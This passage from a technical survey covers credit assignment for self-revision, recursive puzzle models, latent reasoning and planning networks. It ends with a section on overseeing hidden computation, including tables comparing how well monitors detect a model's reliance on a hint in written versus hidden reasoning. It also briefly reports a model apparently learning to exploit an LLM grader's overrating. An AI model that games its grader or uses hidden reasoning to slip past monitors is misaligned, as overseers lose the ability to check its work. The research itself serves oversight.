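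Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, rewards the first answer at full weight. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. The trainer gives the first answer, the ruling and the final answer joint credit, so the first answer benefits from what follows. A right first answer earns 1, a right ruling 0.4, and a right final answer 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4. Starting with a wrong answer can't raise that total, and it limits the model to 1.4 if the opposing answer is right. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% on Gemma-2 9B.

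The method also tests whether a model revises for good reasons. Abbasloo and Cheng gave each model the same first answers to 327 questions and the same counterarguments from seventeen challengers. The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B made the right choice when exactly one side was correct.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
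| First answers only | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |

Much of the change on this model is that it keeps its answer more often, even when a correction is valid. The average still rose by 5.1 points, and by 17.2 on Gemma-2 9B. Rewarding the ruling does not explain the gain, because a version that had to give a ruling but earned no reward for it averaged 74.6% on Qwen3-8B. The reward made the model more likely to keep its answer without improving its decisions on average.

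The third safeguard is to set the starting draft in advance so that the model can't choose it. To train corrective diffusion language models, Zhang and colleagues replace a tenth of the visible words with random wrong ones and train the model to restore the originals. The trained model was better at finding and repairing wrong tokens in programs. Ordinary diffusion models can make a draft worse by continuing to revise it. When each program had one wrong token, Dream-7B had repaired 77.6% of them after one round of revision but only 73.2% after four, because it overwrote correct tokens.

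The drawback of fixed drafts is that their mistakes may differ from the model's own. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on recorded pairs of wrong and right solutions, it kept getting better at repairing recorded mistakes while getting worse at repairing its own. In programming, a model trained this way repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired with SCoRe, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. Zhang and colleagues found that their advantage shrank but persisted when they used errors that were plausible for the original model.

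Other work changes what counts as a successful revision. *PAG* (2025) keeps a SCoRe-style bonus but has the model alternate between solving problems and verifying solutions. It normalizes advantages separately for the two roles. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model may try again after a failure but earns nothing for repeating the failed answer. Its accuracy improved slightly even in tests that allowed only one attempt. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write and then revise code that reproduces a chart. A reward for improvement misses any flaw that the underlying score misses, and the rule-based reward gave full marks to a chart with overlapping text. The researchers therefore added a reward model that could penalize such flaws.

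### Training every draft toward the right answer

Deep supervision trains every draft to match the correct answer instead of rewarding improvement between drafts. This removes the incentive to start badly, because a bad first draft only adds to the loss. However, it requires a complete correct answer for each training problem, which is much more information than a rating.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in June 2025, uses this method to solve Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. It works in rounds. In each round, two small networks update a set of hidden vectors, and an output layer turns one of them into a complete answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gives the loss for round $i$ as

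$$L^i = \ell(\hat y^{\,i},\,y),$$

where $\hat y^{\,i}$ is the round's answer and $y$ the correct one, which is the same in every round. The next round starts from the updated vectors, but gradients do not flow back into earlier rounds. As with SCoRe's attempts, each round gets credit only for its own answer. If it also leaves behind something that will help a later round, it gets no credit for that.

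*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network and about 7 million parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million. TRM stores its current answer in one set of vectors, $y$, and uses another, $z$, as a scratchpad. It updates $z$ six times and then $y$ once, and runs this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds. TRM solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a variant of TRM scored 44.6%, compared with 40.3% for HRM.

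Several experiments show how much the parts contribute. The figures for HRM come from ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, as Jolicoeur-Martineau cites them.

| Part | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM: deep supervision over several rounds | ARC-AGI-1 | 19% | 39% |
| HRM: recursion within a round | ARC-AGI-1 | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| TRM: gradients through a full cycle | Sudoku | 56.5% | 87.4% |
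| TRM: separate scratchpad | Sudoku | 71.9% | 87.4% |

The first row doesn't isolate deep supervision, because adding rounds also gives the model more computation. None of Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments removes deep supervision from TRM. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) tests it more cleanly, using an image generator that runs the same layers four times. Training every loop toward the target gave better results than training only the last one and made images from earlier loops more reliable.

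### Better intermediate work or earlier answers

On ARC-AGI, deep supervision seems mainly to help a model reach its answer in earlier rounds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. Further rounds at test time added less. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. A released version of TRM solved 38.25% of 400 tasks after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last, a difference of nine tasks.

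*AdaLoop* (2026) trains an image question-answering model to give the right answer after every loop, so that it can stop early on easy questions.

The Sudoku results suggest that the hidden computation also matters. A model of HRM's size that predicted the solution directly solved none of the puzzles. TRM's scratchpad has no target of its own and does not resemble a solution when decoded, but removing it lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. Accuracy fell most when gradients reached only the end of a cycle instead of all seven of its updates. Deep supervision appears to depend on conventional credit assignment within each round, where the scratchpad updates get credit for the answer they lead to. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a successor that drops the separate running answer, based on a conjecture that this answer helps mainly by giving access to earlier steps.

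Another option is to give each round its own target. In *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) create the first target by masking or replacing many cells of the correct answer. They change fewer cells in each later target, and the sixth is the correct answer itself. With a small computing budget, this raised the score of a 7-million-parameter model on ARC-AGI-1 from 27.1% to 40.0%. Compared with the full TRM, the gain was only from 40.4% to 41.3%. On Sudoku, the method reached about the same accuracy as TRM but learned more slowly.

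These targets don't teach the model which cells to work out first, because the cells to corrupt are chosen at random. If a target masks half the cells, the best prediction for every cell is an even split between the mask and the correct value, so the model learns only how finished its draft should look. A puzzle solver could provide a sensible order by revealing cells as they become deducible. Asadulaev and colleagues list puzzle solvers as a possible source of targets, but their experiments use only random corruption.

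## Reasoning and planning in hidden states

Deep supervision suits puzzles because the trainer has the complete answer and can compare every draft with it. When a model reasons in hidden vectors before answering a word problem, the trainer can usually check only the final number, and then has to decide what the result implies for vectors nobody can read.

In the plainest form of latent reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word:

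$$h_t = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}).$$

This step is deterministic, so a policy gradient has no probability to raise, just as in the deterministic steps of flow matching. A grader also can't judge $h_t$ directly and can only estimate its value from the answers that follow, which also depend on the words randomly sampled later.

### Credit without a probability

One solution is to score only the written words and let differentiation do the rest. If $h$ stands for all the hidden vectors, $y$ for the text and $A$ for its advantage, the gradient from one sample is

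$$A\left[\,\partial_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,h) + \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)\right].$$

The first term changes how the model writes, given its hidden vectors. The second shifts those vectors in the direction that would have made a good answer more likely. Each hidden step therefore gets a direction instead of a numerical score, and that direction is only a guide to small changes in the vectors. If the hidden reasoning comes before any written word, all the samples for a problem share the same vectors, so comparing their answers can't show whether a very different thought would have worked better.

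Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, built a model called Switch on this principle. It writes one marker to enter hidden mode and another to leave it. The markers are ordinary tokens with probabilities, so GRPO can credit the decision to enter hidden mode, but the hidden positions contribute no term of their own to the objective. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Lantern*, apply the same principle to questions about images. They first train the hidden vectors to match an image encoder's description of the relevant part of the picture. They then reward only right answers and correct formatting, hoping that the vectors will come to encode what the task needs rather than how the region looks.

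Reinforcement learning raised Switch's accuracy on MATH500 from 66.7% to 79.3%, while the share of problems on which it used hidden mode fell from 81% to 58%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better hidden reasoning. The paper gives the same two accuracy figures for all problems and for only those on which the model used hidden mode. If the figures cover only the hidden-mode problems, part of the gain could come from the model no longer using hidden mode on problems it would have got wrong. Switch also writes about 1,700 tokens per problem, so the visible reasoning may have improved instead. A model trained only to imitate written reasoning scored 80.6%.

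### The same advantage for every loop

Looped models avoid the missing probability, because every token they emit comes from an ordinary prediction. GRPO therefore works on them without changes, and its gradient flows back through all the loops. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, argue that the early loops get too weak a signal this way. Their method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), relies on the fact that the output layer can turn the hidden vector after *any* loop into a prediction of the next word. If $P^{(t)}_\theta$ is the prediction after loop $t$ of $T$, and the model writes $g$ answers per problem, the gradient is

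$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta \log P^{(t)}_\theta\big(y_{i,j}\mid x, y_{i,<j}\big)\right], \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t = 1.$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th word of answer $i$, and $\hat A_i$ is the usual advantage of that answer over its group. Putting all the weight on the last loop gives the ordinary policy gradient. Williams and Tureci tried three sets of weights on models with four loops. Equal weights give each loop 0.25. Progressive weights grow with $t^\alpha$, which for $\alpha=1$ gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The third set, used in the main experiments, is the model's estimated probability of stopping after each loop.

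If the model answers "11:05" to the question about the train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, and the checker accepts it, RLTT pushes every loop toward predicting "11" at the point where the model wrote it. This includes the first loop, which may have added only the hour and reached 10:40. If the answer is wrong, RLTT pushes all four loops away from the words the model wrote. A loop thus gets credit for agreeing with the finished output, which makes it finished-looking in the sense used here, regardless of how it got there. This encourages the model to reach its answer earlier. The method is close to deep supervision, except that the target is the model's own rewarded text.

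The early terms are not policy gradients either, because the model draws each word from the last loop's prediction, not from the earlier ones. Raising the word's probability in the earlier loops doesn't necessarily raise the expected reward, so experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

Williams and Tureci trained two sizes of Ouro, an open looped model, for 140 steps on problems from MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent.

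| Test | 1.4B: original | GRPO | RLTT | 2.6B: original | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 12.1 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

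Over the first four tests, RLTT beat GRPO by an average of 5.8 points on the smaller model and 10.9 on the larger. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so scores of 16.7% and 33.3% mean five and ten correct answers. But repeating the test with ten random seeds gave a similar gap (17.7% and 32.3%).

The abstract describes the test conditions as identical, but the token limits were not. The GRPO models could write up to 3,072 tokens on every mathematics test. The RLTT models had the same limit on AIME and BeyondAIME, but only 2,048 on MATH500 and 512 on GSM8K. The imbalance favors GRPO, so it doesn't explain RLTT's lead. It does point to what RLTT changed, which is mainly the length of the answers. A separate test gave the 2.6B models equal limits on MATH500:

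| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.4% | 67.8% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| GRPO | 42.4% | 71.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| RLTT | 78.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 89.8% |

RLTT leads by 36 points at the tightest token limit and by 8 or 9 at the two loosest, so much of its lead comes from finishing in time. The GPQA scores suggest the same. Those questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a model that scores 19.7% must often be running out of tokens before it answers. Still, a 9-point lead at 4,096 tokens is substantial, and it shows no sign of shrinking between 3,072 and 4,096.

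There is less evidence that the *loops* settle earlier. With two loops, the RLTT model scored 81.2% on MATH500, 4.8 points below its score with four, while the GRPO model lost 5.4 points. RLTT improved accuracy at every number of loops, but the model still depended on the later loops nearly as much as the GRPO model did. The choice of loop weights made little difference to MATH500 scores, which ranged from 85.0% to 86.8%. Williams and Tureci also prove that RLTT favors shorter answers, but the proof assumes that each extra word adds uncertainty, and that it adds at least as much under RLTT as under GRPO.

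### Grading what a hidden state would write

RLTT reads each hidden state only as a prediction of one word. Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, has another model read more. The experiments use Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, running its core layers eight times. After each pass $k$, the trainer has the model write out a solution from the hidden state it has reached. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then grades that solution for the quality of its reasoning, $q_k$, and for its progress toward solving the problem, $p_k$. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the total reward is

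$$R = 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1}\,\frac{q_k+p_k}{2}.$$

Ren calls this split outcome-dominant, but as printed it lets the grades outweigh the outcome. The sum can reach 7.7, so the grades can contribute 2.3 to the reward, while a right answer contributes only 0.7. A run with good drafts and a wrong answer could therefore earn a higher reward than one with poor drafts and a right answer.

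LSRL comes closer than RLTT to judging the process, but it has two limits. First, the grader scores what the model would write if it stopped after a given pass, which is a draft of the finished output, like the clean estimate of an image, rather than a transcript of the hidden computation. Second, GRPO turns the total into one advantage for the whole run, so a good third pass gets the same credit as a bad fifth pass.

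On GSM8K, the original model scored 13.5% with eight passes. Rewarding only the answer raised this to 14.5%, and adding the grades raised it to 17.8%. Gains on the harder MATH problems were about one percentage point. Without this training, the original model scored 24.9% on GSM8K when given 32 passes. These are small-scale results, since Ren used only 500 training problems. In one example, the trained model's third draft calculated revenue from planks when the question was about tables. Ren suspects that the grader sometimes overrates such errors and that the model had learned to exploit this.

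### Several answers from one thought

The quality of a thought doesn't always match the correctness of the final answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by branching from intermediate thoughts, much as image researchers branch from a half-finished picture. At each hidden step, the model scores every word in its vocabulary, adds random noise to the scores, and feeds back a weighted mixture of the words' vectors as its thought, perhaps mostly "10" with some "11". The noise makes each thought different and provides an approximate probability for training.

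For each problem, the model produces $K$ thoughts. The trainer freezes each one and draws $M$ answers from it. If thought $i$ has a true success rate of $\mu_i$, then

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\hat\mu_i) = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}{M}}.$$

If the true success rate is 0.6, an estimate from one answer has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the mean of four answers has a standard deviation of 0.245. The mean estimates the right quantity, the value of the state after the thought. The trainer converts these estimates into advantages with GRPO's formula, but it gives every hidden step in a thought the same advantage. It credits the written words separately, by comparing their own answer with all $KM$ answers to the problem.

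Even four answers per thought give a noisy estimate of its success rate. If two thoughts have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and each is scored on four answers, the better thought gets the higher estimate 48% of the time, the worse one gets it 26% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With one answer each, the figures are 30% and 20%, and they tie half the time. The main experiments used two thoughts per problem, so GRPO's rescaling gives a result of three right answers against two the same weight as four against none.

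Zhao and colleagues tested the method, LTC, on two sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 3B model, LTC averaged 70.2% over five tests, compared with 68.5% for GRPO and 69.3% for HRPO, which also reasons in hidden space but doesn't estimate the value of each thought. On the 7B model, LTC averaged 75.3%, GRPO 68.5% and HRPO 74.1%. More than half of LTC's lead over GRPO on the 7B model comes from one science test, ARC-Challenge, where GRPO scored 61.1%, down from 81.8% on the 3B model. HRPO is the more informative comparison, and LTC beats it by about one percentage point at both sizes.

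The 3B model also did worse whenever the researchers removed a part of the method:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.5% | 58.4% |
| Written thoughts instead of hidden ones | 83.2% | 54.6% |
| No random noise in the thoughts | 82.3% | 56.7% |
| One advantage for thought and answer together | 81.6% | 56.1% |
| No imitation of the better thoughts | 81.4% | 57.2% |

The extra loss in the last row trains the model to reproduce its own thoughts, giving more weight to those with higher estimates. On GSM8K, it contributed as much as the separate credit for thoughts.

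A trainer with a fixed budget must choose between more thoughts and more answers per thought. Zhao and colleagues compared several splits on GSM8K:

| Thoughts | Answers per thought | Total answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 82.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 82.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 85.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 83.1% |

Drawing only two answers per thought gave the worst result at both larger budgets, as one would expect if noise in the estimates were the main limit on performance. Each figure is the best of several checkpoints and has a standard error of about a point, so the smaller differences mean little.

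### A policy made from dropout

LTC needs thoughts built from the vocabulary. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, found a way to train models that feed back a plain hidden vector. They use dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units, so that the same input gives a slightly different next vector each time. Their method, SLPO, runs each hidden step several times from the same starting point (four in the main experiments) and treats the results $z_t^{(1)},\dots,z_t^{(K)}$ as draws from a Gaussian:

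$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_t^{(k)}, \qquad \log\tilde\pi_\theta(h_t) = -\frac{\lVert h_t-\mu_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi\sigma_t^2\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector that the run actually used, $d$ is its number of dimensions, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the average spread of the draws. The hidden step now has an approximate probability, so training can credit it as DDPO credits a denoising step. But dropout doesn't produce a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the update only approximately follows the gradient of the expected reward. All the hidden steps in a run get the same advantage.

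SLPO also lets the model vary its number of hidden steps. An added output gives the probability $\rho_t$ of stopping after step $t$, so the chance of stopping at exactly that step is $\rho_t\prod_{k<t}(1-\rho_k)$. If the first two values are 0.2 and 0.5, the model stops at the second step 40% of the time. SLPO first trains this output on the lengths at which the model would have answered correctly, then assigns credit to the stopping decision together with everything else. The paper's most accurate model used an average of 5.8 of the 12 possible hidden steps.

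The experiments cover two latent-reasoning methods, two small language models and three sets of arithmetic problems. In all twelve combinations, SLPO raised the chance that at least one of eight random attempts was right, by up to 12.1 points. Single attempts without dropout improved much less, with the strongest model going from 55.22% to 55.27% on GSM8K. Assigning credit to hidden steps thus mostly made repeated attempts more likely to include a right answer, which is useful if something can pick it out.

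### A chess model that didn't need its thoughts

Carefully assigning credit to a hidden thought is useless if the thought doesn't affect the answer. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether hidden thoughts affected a chess model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The model, an adapted Qwen3-14B, first learned to write a five-section analysis followed by a move. Further training replaced the first two sections with four hidden vectors. The model was then trained with GRPO, using a reward of −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate. Otherwise, the reward was smaller the worse the move was compared with the best one. The gradient reached only the written words, not the hidden vectors.

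On 100 test positions, legal moves rose from 48% to 61% and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none. To find out what the hidden vectors contributed, Kshirsagar replaced or removed them and counted the legal moves again. (The model after training scores 58% here instead of 61% because of small numerical differences between runs.)

| What fills the four hidden positions | Before RL | After RL |
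|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the model's thoughts with random vectors did not reduce performance at either stage, so there is no evidence that the model used their content. The thoughts had little content to use, since their average cosine similarity across different boards was 0.99 (1 means the same direction) both before and after reinforcement learning. Performance collapsed when zeros replaced the thoughts, probably because that input was unlike anything in training rather than because information was lost.

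Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption, but this depends on whether one measures the share of legal moves kept or the number lost. When the disruption used zeros, the model kept 16% of its legal moves after training, compared with 2% before. However, it lost 49 legal moves after training, compared with 47 before.

In a further experiment, each hidden position held a sampled word so that training could assign credit to the thoughts. The share of legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%, and 15 false checkmates remained. Kshirsagar notes that the gradient estimate was biased, so the result doesn't prove that better thoughts were unavailable.

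The study is limited to one training run per stage and one task. A retest of only the trained model, on 1,000 positions, found that removing the thoughts did cause a small but real drop in performance, while replacing their content still did not. The model also never got better at choosing moves. At every stage it found the best one 9% or 10% of the time, about as often as if it had picked legal moves at random. Three of the five sections of its analysis remained in words. A model that writes out most of its analysis and doesn't plan ahead may gain little from four hidden vectors, so results could differ on harder tasks.

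Switch may be such a case. Kshirsagar reports that Yang and colleagues altered the hidden vectors on problems that Switch had solved using hidden mode. Replacing the vectors with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the hidden step reduced it by 19.0 points, and substituting random vectors of the same size reduced it by 9.5 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the hidden step does problem-specific work. But because the model had already solved every problem, any change in its answers could only lower the score, and some of the 9.5 points may be ordinary instability. All three figures are multiples of 1/21, so the test may have covered as few as 21 problems. In both studies, zeros severely reduced performance, but how much the content of the vectors matters remains unclear.

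### Planning models that need not depict the world

Hidden computation can also look ahead, by simulating what would happen after each possible move. A planner doesn't need this simulation to resemble the world. It needs only the right values, and researchers call a model that provides them value equivalent. Let $r(s,a)$ be the true reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ the true chance of landing in state $s'$, and let $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ be the model's versions. The model is value equivalent for a given set of policies $\pi$ and value functions $v$ if, for all of them and in every state,

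$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0.2 or one worth 0.8. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 0.5 gives the correct expected value but predicts the wrong next state. Fewer models satisfy the equation when it must hold for more policies and value functions, and if it must hold for all of them, the model has to match the world exactly.

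MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019 that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a model of this general kind. One network turns the current position into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third predicts from any hidden state how the game will go and which moves look promising. MuZero searches many moves ahead without ever drawing a board. In training it follows $K$ moves of a recorded game and minimizes

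$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}\big(u_{t+k},\,r^{k}\big)+\ell^{v}\big(z_{t+k},\,v^{k}\big)+\ell^{p}\big(\pi_{t+k},\,p^{k}\big)\Big].$$

The three terms compare the model's predictions with the observed reward $u$, the eventual result $z$ and the move probabilities $\pi$ that the search produced. In a board game, $z$ is who won, and every hidden state along the way gets $z$ as its target. Over many games, the prediction of $z$ therefore approaches the value of the state.

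No term in the training loss requires the hidden state to show where the pieces are. That doesn't matter much in chess, where nearly everything on the board affects the result. But suppose a delivery robot with this kind of planner is rewarded for each package that arrives, and it can either go around a vase or knock it over. If both routes take equally long, they have the same reward and value, so the model may represent them by the same hidden state. Even a perfect decoding of the plan would then not reveal the vase. The hidden state may still include the vase, since the camera image contains it, but the training loss doesn't require it to.

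### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Some networks trained only on game reward form plans that researchers can read. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters that runs three layers three times before each move. It learned from a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target and −0.1 for each move, with no training to predict future positions.

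The researchers fitted linear probes to the network's hidden state. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would later leave each square and identified at least 90% of those moves 50 steps in advance. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the hidden state to make the probe indicate a different direction. The box followed the edit 49% of the time. The figure was 82% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the other directions that did not obviously ruin the level. A probe for the player's path also predicted well, but edits based on it changed behavior in only 7% of cases. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

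These plans improve with time, and the network learned to take extra time. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 per move. Its plans were worse at the start of these loops than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved about 60% faster during the loops. Making the network wait six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early loops and let it solve 4.7% more levels. Networks retrained with a smaller penalty for a "do nothing" action increasingly stood still instead of walking in circles.

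Training preserves pacing because it credits moves with later rewards. A loop of four moves reduces the reward by 0.4 and finishing adds 10, so the loop raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points (ignoring the smaller rewards for boxes). A rule that credited each move only with its immediate gain would eliminate pacing, because the loop changes nothing on the board. An observer who judged the moves one at a time would probably call them pointless, even though they help.

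*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the same network stores and builds its plans. Its hidden state consists of 96 grids, or channels, laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements redirected the network in 86% of cases, slightly more than the best probe.

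The network builds a route by extending it one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along the route and erase it so another can replace it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network has therefore learned, from rewards alone, part of a model of the game, including where a push will take a box and which pushes are impossible. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

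The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans, though its researchers had low confidence in that conclusion. The 2025 study suggests a partial answer, since the strength of a route works as a rough measure of its value. Unlike the reward, however, this measure leaves out the penalty for each move. The network takes whichever route connects box and target first, which is usually the shorter one, but the researchers could manipulate it into taking the longer one.

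Sokoban is a favorable case for reading a network's plans. The reward depends on where the boxes go, so a network that plans well has to keep track of them. This one did so in a way that people could decipher, though 21 of its 96 channels had no clear meaning. The same training would not have pushed the network to represent an object that didn't affect the reward, such as a vase in the corner.

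## Overseeing computation trained on final results

To learn what happened between a prompt and a finished output, an overseer has to obtain the intermediate states, work out what they contain, and check that the content affects the result. The researchers who studied the Sokoban player did all three, but success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Judgments of the finished output don't help with any of these steps, because training credits a state for leading to a good result and gives it no extra credit for being readable.

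A developer can save every noisy image, half-masked text and hidden vector a model produces, but an outside tester sees only what the developer shares. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its written reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

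An overseer who can save a state may still not understand it. Noisy images and half-masked texts come with the model's prediction of the finished output, but a hidden vector must be translated, often with a probe that researchers train to predict one property from it.

Even a correct reading may describe something the model doesn't use. In the Sokoban network, one probe predicted the player's path well, but edits based on it rarely changed that path. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that language models reason mainly in hidden states and that their written reasoning is only a partial report. Wang treats probe results as suggestive and gives more weight to interventions if they keep the amount of computation fixed. Otherwise the extra computation might explain the result, since on some tasks meaningless filler text preserves much of the benefit of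 written reasoning. To show that a written step matters, an experimenter would have to show that changing its content changes the answer and that filler of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared how well monitors work on written and hidden reasoning. They asked models the same questions twice, once with an added remark in which the user suggests an answer. If $\hat y_1$ is the model's answer with the hint and $\hat y_0$ its answer without, then

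$$Y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y_1\neq \hat y_0 \text{ and } \hat y_1=y_{\text{hint}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$Y=1$ means that the hint changed the answer. The monitor receives only the run with the hint and has to estimate whether $Y=1$.

All four models come from the same 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. One answers immediately, and one writes out its reasoning. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in a few hidden vectors. CODI trains a single network to reason both in written steps and in hidden vectors. It pulls the network's internal state just before the answer when reasoning in hidden vectors toward its state at the same point when reasoning in written steps. SIM-CoT adds a decoder trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

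At first the hint lowered the latent models' accuracy, with CODI's falling from 55.5% to 30.7% on GSM8K. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every model further on a mixture that included hinted questions, until accuracy with a hint was above 93%. Accuracy without hints barely changed. They also saved versions of the models during this training, so that they could test the monitors on models that relied on the hint at different rates.

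The simplest monitor flags any answer that matches the hint. The second kind is a language model trained to classify text, which can be the answer, the written reasoning or a translation of the hidden vectors. The translation comes from either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden vector and takes the most likely words. The last monitor is a probe on the model's internal activations at the answer. A monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random case of reliance on the hint as more suspicious than a random case without reliance, so 0.5 is guessing. ECQA consists of common-sense questions. The two columns marked "new" give scores on data the monitors were not trained on.

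| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
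| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
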